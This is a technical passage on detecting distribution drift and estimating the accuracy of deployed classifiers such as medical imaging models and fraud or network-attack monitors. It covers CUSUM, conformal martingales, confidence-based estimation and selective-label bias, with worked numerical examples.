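Artificial alterations may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real change using 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto. The X-rays were taken from January 2016 to December 2020. When the first wave of COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs became much more frequent. The mix of images also changed because fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses.

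The monitored model was a neural network that looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers had adapted it to the hospital with 10,000 X-rays from early 2016. They tracked its AUC, averaged over the findings, and compared this with three drift tests that needed no correct labels. One test reduced each image to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, another used the model's 14 outputs, and the third used both. All three applied MMD to these values.

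For the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. If a period had too few images, they lengthened it. The AUC stayed fairly stable throughout the first wave. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Some delay was inevitable, since for the first two weeks after a change, most of the images in a 30-day sample come from before it.

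Although the drift test detected a change, the AUC may have stayed stable because the model remained just as good at recognising its 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19 itself. The AUC may also have been misleading, because software extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy could have changed too. Averaging also hid some effects. In an experiment that changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive but very noisy.

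Kore and colleagues then simulated changes in the patient population. They replaced between 5% and 50% of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients, and compared the result with 4,000 ordinary images. The combined test detected the change when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients over 65 or for inpatients.

Group size explains part of this difference. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so a 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to 10.7%. People over 65 were already 62% of patients, and the same replacement would raise their share only to 63.9%. But group size cannot be the whole explanation, because the tests detected extra inpatients, the largest class of patient, more easily than extra outpatients, who were much rarer. The researchers could not explain the pattern. They warn that a hospital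 relying on such a test might get less protection for some groups of patients than for others.

Sample size made a large difference. In an experiment that increased the share of men, the combined test never came close to significance with 500 images, even when images of men replaced half the sample. With 4,000 images, it detected the change only once they replaced at least 40% of the sample. Samples of 500 had been enough to detect the shift caused by COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic changed the images far more than a different balance of men and women would.

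Trillium produced about 130 usable X-rays a day on average, so 4,000 would take a month to collect, and smaller hospitals would need longer. The p-values also had no correction for repeated testing, so a hospital that ran the test every month at the 5% level should expect a false drift alarm roughly every 20 months.

Kore and colleagues recommend using drift tests to prompt further checks, including on how a hospital chooses its labelled cases. Suppose 90% of patients are men and reviewers check cases from 90 men and 10 women each month. If a model is 90% accurate for men and 80% for women, the reviewers will measure its accuracy at about 89%. If the population then becomes 90% women, true accuracy falls to 81%, but reviewers using the same sampling plan will still measure about 89%. A drift test could alert them that their sample no longer matches their patients.

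### Adding up small daily differences

Operators who receive data continuously can accumulate evidence from day to day instead of testing each batch afresh. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with one line of arithmetic:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the day's departure from normal, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and S starts at 0. The drift alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The effect of an isolated bad day soon fades, because S loses k every day and cannot fall below 0, but a persistent change keeps raising S.

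In the network example, the monitor normally logs 107.4 alarms a day, and the new attacks reduce the average to 100.8. A count of this kind has a standard deviation close to the square root of its mean, or about 10.4, so the drop is 0.64 standard deviations. Since the operator is looking for a fall, x_t is the number of standard deviations by which the day's count is below 107.4. A sensible k is half the change one wants to detect, here 0.32. The calculation might begin like this:

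| Day | Alarms in the log | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 92 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 110 | −0.25 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 97 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 120 | −1.21 | 0.04 |

The threshold h determines both how often the method gives a false drift alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, defines the average run length to a false alarm as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for normally distributed data. With b = h + 1.166 and a change of exactly 2k, it becomes

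average days to a false alarm = (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k²

average days to detect the change = (e^(−2kb) + 2kb − 1) / 2k²

For k = 0.32 and h = 5, b is 6.166 and 2kb is 3.95. The operator would get a false drift alarm about every 230 days and detect the new attacks after about 14 days. Other thresholds give a different balance between false alarms and detection delay.

| h | Average time to a false drift alarm | Average delay | Attacks missed during the delay |
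|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 days | 8 days | 77 |
| 5 | 228 days | 14 days | 132 |
| 8 | 4.6 years | 24 days | 216 |
| 10 | 17 years | 30 days | 273 |

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives a general property of CUSUM. As the threshold rises, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially, while the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. According to the review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), CUSUM also gives the shortest possible delay for a given average run length, if one judges each method by its delay after the least favourable earlier data. The review calls this standard pessimistic, and the result assumes that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change.

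A smaller change takes much longer to detect. If the network received five attacks a day instead of ten, the same loss of recall would lower the count by only 0.32 standard deviations. With k and h reset to keep the false alarm rate at one every 230 days, detection would take about 35 days on average.

CUSUM can also detect the slow growth that a rolling baseline misses. In the earlier example of a patient count that grows by one a day, a CUSUM with a fixed starting level, k = 0.32 and h = 5 would usually raise an alarm within about two weeks.

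All these figures assume that ordinary traffic is stable. A fall of just 0.025 in the average harmless score would set off the same drift alarm as the new attacks, and a rise of that size would hide the attacks from CUSUM as well as from a ten-day average. Quiet weekends and other regular patterns also cause trouble unless the operator adjusts for them.

### Windows that change length

CUSUM requires the operator to choose a normal level and the size of change to detect in advance. Adaptive-window methods estimate the normal level from the stream itself. ADWIN, a well-known example from 2007, keeps a window of recent values and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

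Suppose the window holds 40 days of alarm counts from before the new attacks and 20 from after. The averages differ by 6.6, with a standard error of about 2.8. That difference, 2.3 standard errors, would be significant in an ordinary 5% test, but a method that tries many cuts every day needs a stricter cutoff, so it would probably keep all 60 days in the window. With 100 days before the change and 60 after, the same difference is 3.9 standard errors and much more likely to meet the stricter cutoff.

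Because the window grows while conditions seem stable, it covers more past data than a seven-day baseline and is better at finding slow changes. After a detection, however, it keeps only the newer data. If nobody investigates the drift alarm, the method treats the lower count as normal and gives no further warning about the attacks the monitor is missing.

### Betting that conditions have changed

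A daily test at the 5% level will eventually give a false drift alarm, and so will CUSUM. Conformal test martingales can limit the chance of ever giving one, however long they run. The method gives each new item a strangeness score v and compares it with the scores of n earlier items. If no two scores are equal, the conformal p-value is

p = (number of earlier scores above v + u) / (n + 1)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the new item is stranger than all but two of 99 earlier ones. Its p-value is then between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as conditions stay the same, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

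An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that conditions have changed. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p for each new p-value p. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If conditions have not changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler cannot make money on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that, in that case, the chance of the stake ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false drift alarm.

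If conditions change so that every p-value falls between 0 and 0.5, the stake grows by about 24% per item on average and reaches 100 after roughly 21 items. If only one item in a thousand changes, nearly all the p-values remain as they were, so the gambler has almost no advantage.

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any lasting change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a weighted version that is meant to adjust to covariate shift before raising an alarm. In its example, a model predicts sepsis risk from age. No alarm is necessary if a hospital starts to see more young adults, who were common in the training data and whose risk is easy to predict. Somebody should investigate if most patients are suddenly much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

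WATCH runs two martingales together. One scores only the inputs, using each item's distance from its nearest neighbours, and needs no labels. The main one scores the model's errors, for instance the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, so it needs a correct answer for each item. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH starts to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. It gives earlier items of that kind proportionally more weight when it calculates the main p-value:

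p = (total weight of earlier items with scores above v) + u × (weight of the new item)

The weights add up to 1. If they correctly describe the new mix of inputs, and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, the p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the main stake doesn't grow. If the main martingale still gives an alarm, either that relation has changed or the weights are wrong, perhaps because the new inputs are unlike anything in the earlier data. An alarm from the main martingale while the input martingale stays low suggests concept drift, as with the new microbe.

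In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 items. The model's predicted ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the change did no harm. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adjusted and did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted version raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did at the most severe level.

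The researchers also created harmful concept drift in three datasets and counted how many items each method needed to detect it. Both methods in the table had at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. The older one tracks how often the true value falls outside the predicted range.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
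| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Operators can detect changes faster if they accept occasional false alarms. A variant called Shiryaev-Roberts allows at most one false alarm per 20,000 items on average, and it needed 102, 156 and 143 items to detect the change on the same data. Its advantage over an older method with the same allowance was smaller, and it had no advantage on the bicycle data.

A 2026 revision of *WATCH* corrected a theorem that had omitted an assumption needed for successive p-values to be independent. The covariate shift adjustment used in the experiments satisfies this assumption, so the correction does not affect the experimental results.

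### Which tests need correct labels

| Method | What it compares | Correct labels for new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | One feature or score at a time | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Many features together | No |
| Black-box shift detection | The model's predictions | No |
| CUSUM or adaptive window | Any daily or item-by-item figure | Only if the figure is an error rate |
| Input martingale in WATCH | Inputs | No |
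| Main martingale in WATCH | Prediction errors | Yes |

Tests without labels can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. In the sepsis example, the new microbe changes children's risk but not the number of children who come to hospital, so a test on patients' ages would find nothing. The main martingale in WATCH could detect the change, but only as outcomes became known. A bank would have to wait for fraud reports, on top of the method's own delay.

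## Can one tell, without labels, whether a change has made the monitor worse?

Operators can tell without labels whether a change has made a monitor worse, but only if they assume something about how the correct answers relate to the inputs. Several methods use such assumptions to estimate a model's accuracy, and in some tests their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true value. But no method works for every kind of change, and when attacks are rare, an error of one percentage point in estimated accuracy can hide the loss of most of a monitor's recall.

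### Three claims a drift alarm might support

Someone who sees a drift alarm may conclude that the data have changed, that the change affects something the model uses, or that the model now performs worse. But data can change without affecting anything the model uses, and even a change that does can leave performance no worse.

A change in the data makes a monitor's performance worse only when mistakes become more common, as happened when the attackers in the network example changed their method. If a company adopts longer user names, which its network monitor ignores, the data change but every score stays the same. If staff then start to send larger files, many scores may rise a little, but the monitor makes no new mistakes unless some scores cross the threshold. The study of Toronto chest X-rays by Kore and colleagues found a real case in which the data changed with little effect on performance,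 since its drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 while the model's AUC stayed fairly stable.

### An experiment that tests the claims separately

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the three claims on two chest X-ray classifiers that other researchers had trained and released. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, from which a final linear layer computes the outputs. Badea and colleagues concentrated on the outputs for five findings, such as an enlarged heart. One drift test compared the internal numbers, after reducing them to 64, and another compared the five outputs. Both used an approximation of MMD on samples of 200 images.

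Badea and colleagues first changed each classifier's internal numbers in a way that could not affect any output. For example, if a model's score is 3a + b, adding 1 to a and subtracting 3 from b leaves the score unchanged. With 1,024 internal numbers and only 18 outputs, many such changes are possible. The researchers applied changes of three sizes to each classifier, and no output moved by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in all six cases, and the test on outputs raised none. The first test had correctly detected a change in the data, but the classifiers performed just as well as before.

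They then altered the images themselves with ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Across both classifiers, the test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, both tests gave false alarms only 3% to 7% of the time.

The internal test is not always the more sensitive of the two. It raised no alarm in six attempts when the researchers made a change that lay entirely outside the 64 numbers it used. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, they shifted the outputs directly by a fixed amount. The larger shifts made the predictions worse and set off the output test every time, but the internal test never raised an alarm, presumably because the shift needed only a tiny change inside the network.

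### Which signals predicted harm

The study measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the finding, 0 if not). A higher score is worse. For each signal, the researchers fitted a simple relation between the size of the signal and the rise in the Brier score, using nine kinds of alteration and one classifier. They then used that relation to predict the rise for the tenth kind on the other classifier. The table divides the average error of these predictions by the error from always guessing the average harm of the other nine kinds, so a signal is useful only if its value is below 1.

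| Signal | Predicting a worse Brier score | Predicting a worse AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in output probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Average change in logits | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Average change in internal numbers | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on internal numbers | 1.11 | 0.57 |

For the Brier score, the three signals at the top of the table did significantly better than both of the study's simple baselines, the second of which guesses from the strength of the alteration. Neither internal signal did. For AUC the order was nearly reversed, although the researchers did not test those differences for significance. The success with the Brier score may come partly from the signal and the score using the same probabilities.

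The two classifiers also fell short of the average AUC of at least 0.75 that the study's plan required, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. The plan did not specify what to do if both failed, so the researchers kept them and made no claims about clinical use. The low scores do not affect the result for the six changes that left the outputs alone, because it follows from algebra, but stronger classifiers might have produced a different ranking of signals. The two classifiers in the follow-up had AUCs of about 0.77 and showed the same separation between detecting a change and detecting harm.

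All 30 alterations affected every image, so the alarm rates do not apply to changes confined to rare items, such as a new kind of attack.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods skip the drift test and estimate accuracy directly. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so a model that is 84% confident on average is estimated to be 84% accurate. But many models are overconfident, and become more so on unfamiliar data.

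Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, corrects for this with labelled reference data. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on the reference data.
2. Find a confidence threshold t such that the share of reference items below t equals that error rate.
3. Calculate the share of new items below t. This is the estimated error rate on the new data.

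Here is an illustrative case with ten reference items and ten new ones, each sorted by confidence.

| Reference item: confidence | Was the model right? | New item: confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | Yes | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 0.92 | Yes | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | No | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.71 |
| 0.74 | No | 0.66 |
| 0.65 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.58 | No | 0.55 |

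The model got three of the ten reference items wrong, so the threshold must be a value with three reference items below it, such as 0.77. Five of the ten new items are below 0.77, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Average confidence would have given an estimate of 78%.

The threshold does not identify individual mistakes. One reference item above it (0.90) was wrong and one below it (0.65) was right, and the two cancel out. ATC works on new data if these two kinds of exception are still equally common.

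Garg and colleagues tested the method on many image and text datasets. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for a version of ATC that measures confidence by how unevenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. The researchers first adjusted the confidence scores on reference data.

| New data | Average confidence | Agreement between two models | ATC |
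|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, images from other collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but all three methods did much worse when the new data contained subtypes missing from the training data. A monitor faces this kind of change when someone uses a new method of attack.

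These figures are also for accuracy, which is a poor measure of a monitor for rare events. In the network example, the monitor made about 102 mistakes a day before the attackers changed their method and 109 afterwards. Its recall fell from 75% to 9%, but its accuracy fell by only 0.07 percentage points. Even the smallest average error in the table is more than ten times that fall in accuracy.

### When the confidence threshold carries over

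Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in one simple case, where a shortcut becomes less reliable and nothing else changes. Suppose each item contains real evidence for its correct class, with a strength spread evenly across items between 0.1 and 2.1. A shortcut feature adds 0.6 to this evidence when it points to the correct class and subtracts 0.6 when it points to the wrong one. The model picks the class that the total favours, and its confidence depends on the size of the total.

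When the shortcut helps, the total is at least 0.7 and the model is always right. When it misleads, the total ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the model is wrong in 25% of those cases. If the shortcut misleads on 10% of the reference items, the overall error rate is 2.5%. ATC then sets its threshold at a total of ±0.25, and a quarter of the misleading cases and none of the others fall between those two values.

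If the shortcut later misleads for 60% of items, the true error rate rises to 15%. A quarter of those items fall below the threshold, so ATC also estimates 15%.

ATC can fail if the real evidence gets weaker. Suppose it ranges only from 0.1 to 0.7, while the shortcut still misleads the model on 10% of items. The totals for those items run from −0.5 to 0.1, and the model gets 83% of them wrong, but only 58% of those items are below the confidence threshold. ATC therefore estimates an overall error rate of 5.8% when the true rate is 8.3%. Garg and colleagues describe this failure in general terms and note that it makes the model look better than it is.

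### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data from different random starting points and estimate the error rate as the share of new items on which they disagree. The idea is that the two models will often give different answers where the training data do not determine the answer.

The estimate is right only if the models share a particular proportion of their mistakes. With two classes, if each model is wrong on 20% of items, they disagree on 20% only when each shares half its mistakes with the other. If they make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the estimated error rate is zero. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this method was off by about 5 points on one collection of small photographs and by 24 points on handwritten digits from other sources.

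Two monitors trained on the same old attacks may well agree that a new kind of attack is harmless.

### Learning to predict the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each item. The second model needs labelled data for training, but not once it is in use.

The second model's error predictions are noisy, so the method counts the large ones instead of averaging them all. It uses more labelled data to choose one cutoff for a large true error and another for a large predicted error, and it selects items whose predicted error is above the second cutoff. It chooses the pair of cutoffs that finds as many of the large true errors as possible while limiting the share of false selections. For example, suppose the first model makes large errors on 100 of 1,000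 labelled items. If a pair of cutoffs selects 100 items, 80 of them correctly, it finds 80% of the large errors, and 20% of its selections are false. The method then tracks the share of incoming items it selects and treats a rise from 10% to, say, 18% as evidence of harm.

The tracking is sequential and limits false alarms, like the martingales in WATCH. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes an earlier, similar test, but that test needs the true errors.

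The method depends on the quality of the second model. Badea and colleagues built a simplified version for their X-ray classifiers, and their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. The share of selected images then predicted harm no better than guessing the average. They point out that this was not a fair test of the original method, because their second model was weak and they left out the sequential part. The result still shows that an operator should check how well the second model predicts errors before relying on it. Even a good second model has learned from past errors, so it may not recognise the signs of a new kind.

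### Watching for disagreement among plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a three-stage method, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M looks for a rise in disagreement instead of estimating the error rate.

The builders train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the logits for each item, instead of one fixed set. They average over this distribution to get the main model's answer. Random draws from it serve as the answers of many alternative models that fit the training data about as well as the main model does.

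To calibrate, the method takes a batch of m held-out items from the reference data and draws K alternative sets of answers. For each set, it calculates the share of items whose answer differs from the main model's, then records the largest share. It repeats this for many batches to estimate what the largest share usually is. This step needs no labels.

During deployment, the method does the same for a batch of m new items. It raises an alarm if the largest share exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from calibration, which gives a false alarm rate of about 10% if nothing has changed.

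Suppose that, in batches of 50, the most divergent alternative usually disagrees with the main model on at most six items. If an alternative disagrees on 11 items in a new batch, the method raises an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three collections where the model was known to have got worse. The table gives the share of tests in which each method raised an alarm. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that has to keep the training data and retrain models during use.

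| New data | D3M, 10 items | D3M, 50 items | Detectron, 50 items | Black-box shift detection, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| A newer set of small photographs | 40% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Heart disease patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% | 46% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron on the tissue slides and somewhat worse on the other two collections with 50 items. Its results varied widely on the heart disease data, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. It is sensitive to its settings, and a bad enough value for one of them makes it always raise an alarm.

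Another test of D3M used models that predict from hospital records whether patients will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M gave few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got clearly worse as older patients were added, and D3M detected the decline.

### What disagreement can show

D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. If this is true and the possible alternatives include a model that is always right, that model must disagree with the main model more than before when the main model gets worse.

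More disagreement does not necessarily mean worse performance, because the alternatives can disagree with the main model where the main model is right. Nguyen and colleagues offer a condition under which it would, but no real shift can meet it. The disagreement rate must rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old inputs and the new ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is itself an event, so its rate cannot rise by more than that distance, as an inequality in the same proof confirms. A D3M alarm therefore means that the training data no longer determine the answers, which in the experiments usually coincided with worse performance.

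Rare attacks are another difficulty. In the network example, a batch of 50 items has a 95% chance of containing no attacks, so the method would mostly measure disagreement about harmless traffic.

### Reproducing the change on labelled data

If operators know what has changed, they can make the same change to old labeled data and measure the effect. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

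Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some listening records to their users and entered zeros, in which case those users are no more likely to leave than before. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but its accuracy may differ.

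When the population changes, the operator reweights the reference data to match. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for Dutch users and 70% for German ones, and the share of Dutch users falls from 80% to 40%. Giving more weight to the German users in the reference data lowers the estimated accuracy from 86% to 78%. When the data has a fault, the operator puts the same fault into the reference data and keeps the old labels, since the users' behaviour has not changed.

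Using the wrong method can be worse than doing nothing. Leest and colleagues compared reweighting with optimal transport, which pairs new items with reference items and carries over their labels. Optimal transport suits a shift caused by a data fault. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
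| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Their own method treats the two sources separately. It uses the software's records of its own operation, such as whether each match succeeded, to find faults and copy them into the reference data. It then reweights the reference data to match the new population, using only inputs the faults did not affect, and scores the model's predictions against the known labels. In tests with missing data on the music service, the average error in estimated AUC was 0.15 when no change was assumed, 0.07 with ordinary reweighting and 0.05 with the combined method. The combined method was usually the best on the other datasets too, though not for every measure.

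The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in most tests, gave the method information about all of them. When it had information about only some of four simultaneous faults, its estimates were less accurate. In a 12-week illustration, where labels arrived after 37 days, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop came as the share of users who left almost doubled in a week, and none of the simulated faults had caused it.

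Unlike the other methods, this one could reveal some losses of recall even when attacks are rare. If the network monitor started recording zero failed logins for every item, as in the earlier example, an operator who noticed the fault could set the same count to zero in past traffic containing known attacks. The operator would then see recall fall. The method would not help with a new kind of attack, because the labelled data contain no examples of it.

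### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to all these methods. To see why it holds, suppose a bank's monitor scores the same 1,000 payments in two possible worlds that differ only in the correct answers. Each payment has the same recorded features in both worlds, so the monitor gives it the same score.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that raise an alarm | 100 | 100 |
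| Frauds among them | 80 | 80 |
| Payments that raise no alarm | 900 | 900 |
| Frauds among them | 10 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 74% |
| Recall | 89% | 25% |

Any method that uses only the reference data, the new inputs and the model's outputs must give the same estimate in both worlds, because all three are the same in each. An estimate of 97% is wrong by 23 points in world B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 85.5%, is wrong by 11.5 points in both. Neither more unlabelled data nor a better model of the inputs would help.

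Accuracy on the new data can be worked out for every classifier if and only if the reference data, the new inputs and one's assumptions leave just one possibility for P(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers in the new data. If two possibilities remain, some classifier's accuracy differs between them. Estimating accuracy for every classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

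This rules out a method that is right under every kind of shift, but it doesn't rule out accurate estimates when the kind of shift is known. Under covariate shift, reweighting the reference data works as long as they cover all the new inputs. Under label shift, the operator can work out the new base rate from the model's predictions and then reweight the classes.

But unlabelled data may not show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose that in the bank example from the first section, alarms double from 1,079 to 2,158 a day, and the operator sees only whether each payment raised an alarm. Under covariate shift, alarms are as likely to be correct as before. Under label shift, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, so fraud must have become much more common.

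| | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that raise an alarm | 160 | 1,173 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 293 |
| Recall | 89% | 80% |

Both columns fit the unlabelled data perfectly, but one has almost 15 times as many missed frauds as the other. Garg and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every classifier in a similar example with two normal distributions.

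The extreme case is concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which drift tests cannot detect without labels. Solozobov (2026) illustrates this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* with data on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the relation between the borrowers' features and the outcomes but not the features themselves, none of his label-free signals moved.

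Each method in this section gets round the limit with its own assumption.

| Method | What it assumes | A change that would mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | The old confidence threshold still leaves a share of items below it equal to the error rate | New attacks that the model confidently rates as harmless |
| Agreement between models | Models disagree about as often as each is wrong | New attacks that both models miss |
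| Learned error estimator | The signs of a large error are the same as before | A kind of mistake absent from the labelled data |
| D3M | The correct answer for each input has not changed, and alternatives diverge where the main model fails | Harmless-looking behaviour that becomes a sign of fraud |
| Counterfactual model testing | The operator knows about the data faults, and the unaffected inputs capture the change in population | A sudden change in behaviour among users who look the same as before |

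Operators can check part of the last assumption using their software's records. The other assumptions concern the correct answers to new items, so operators cannot confirm them from unlabelled data alone.

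## Why do a monitor's own alarms not show what it misses?

A monitor's alarms do not show what it misses because people usually check only the items that raised an alarm. Those checks measure precision but not recall, which also depends on the attacks that raised no alarm. To find those attacks, people have to check items that the monitor rated harmless. When attacks are rare, they may have to check thousands of items to find a handful.

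### Correct answers for flagged items only

In the network example, investigators check about 107 alarms a day and confirm seven or eight attacks, so they know precision is about 7%. Every attack they know about raised an alarm. If they calculated recall from the checked items alone, they would get 100%, even after the attackers changed their method.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. A court may want to predict which defendants would miss their trial or commit another crime if released, but nobody can observe what a defendant kept in jail would have done. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that system is supposed to improve.

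Statisticians can correct for this under certain conditions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives two: the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of items to check and the correct answer, and every kind of item must have some chance of being checked. A monitor with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, because items below the threshold have no chance of being checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete.

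Without these conditions, the data may support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where a judge knows things that are not in the records.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests and call it verification bias. Patients with an abnormal result usually have a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but most patients with a normal result do not. In one study of lung scans for blood clots, cited in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test.

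In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an imaginary screening programme with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, an apparent recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Dividing the 50 detected and 5 missed cases by these shares gives about 67 cases among all patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal scans, so the scan's recall is about 67 out of 117, or 57%.

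The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases, but one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

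### Retraining on checked items

Retraining can make the gap permanent. Suppose the network operator retrains the monitor every month and labels all unchecked items harmless. Of the ten attacks a day that use the new method, about one enters the training data labeled as an attack and nine enter labeled as harmless. The retrained monitor may therefore learn that the method is usually harmless and score later attacks even lower.

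If the operator leaves unchecked items out of the training data, the wrong labels disappear, but the only new attacks left are those that scored above the threshold. These are probably the most similar to the old attacks.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that leaving out unchecked items can take a model as far as possible from the best one, even if the population does not change. In a lending version of their example, there are two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and a limit B. It gives the first kind, 10% of applicants, a predicted repayment probability of σ(θ), and the other 90% a probability of σ(−θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least one half.

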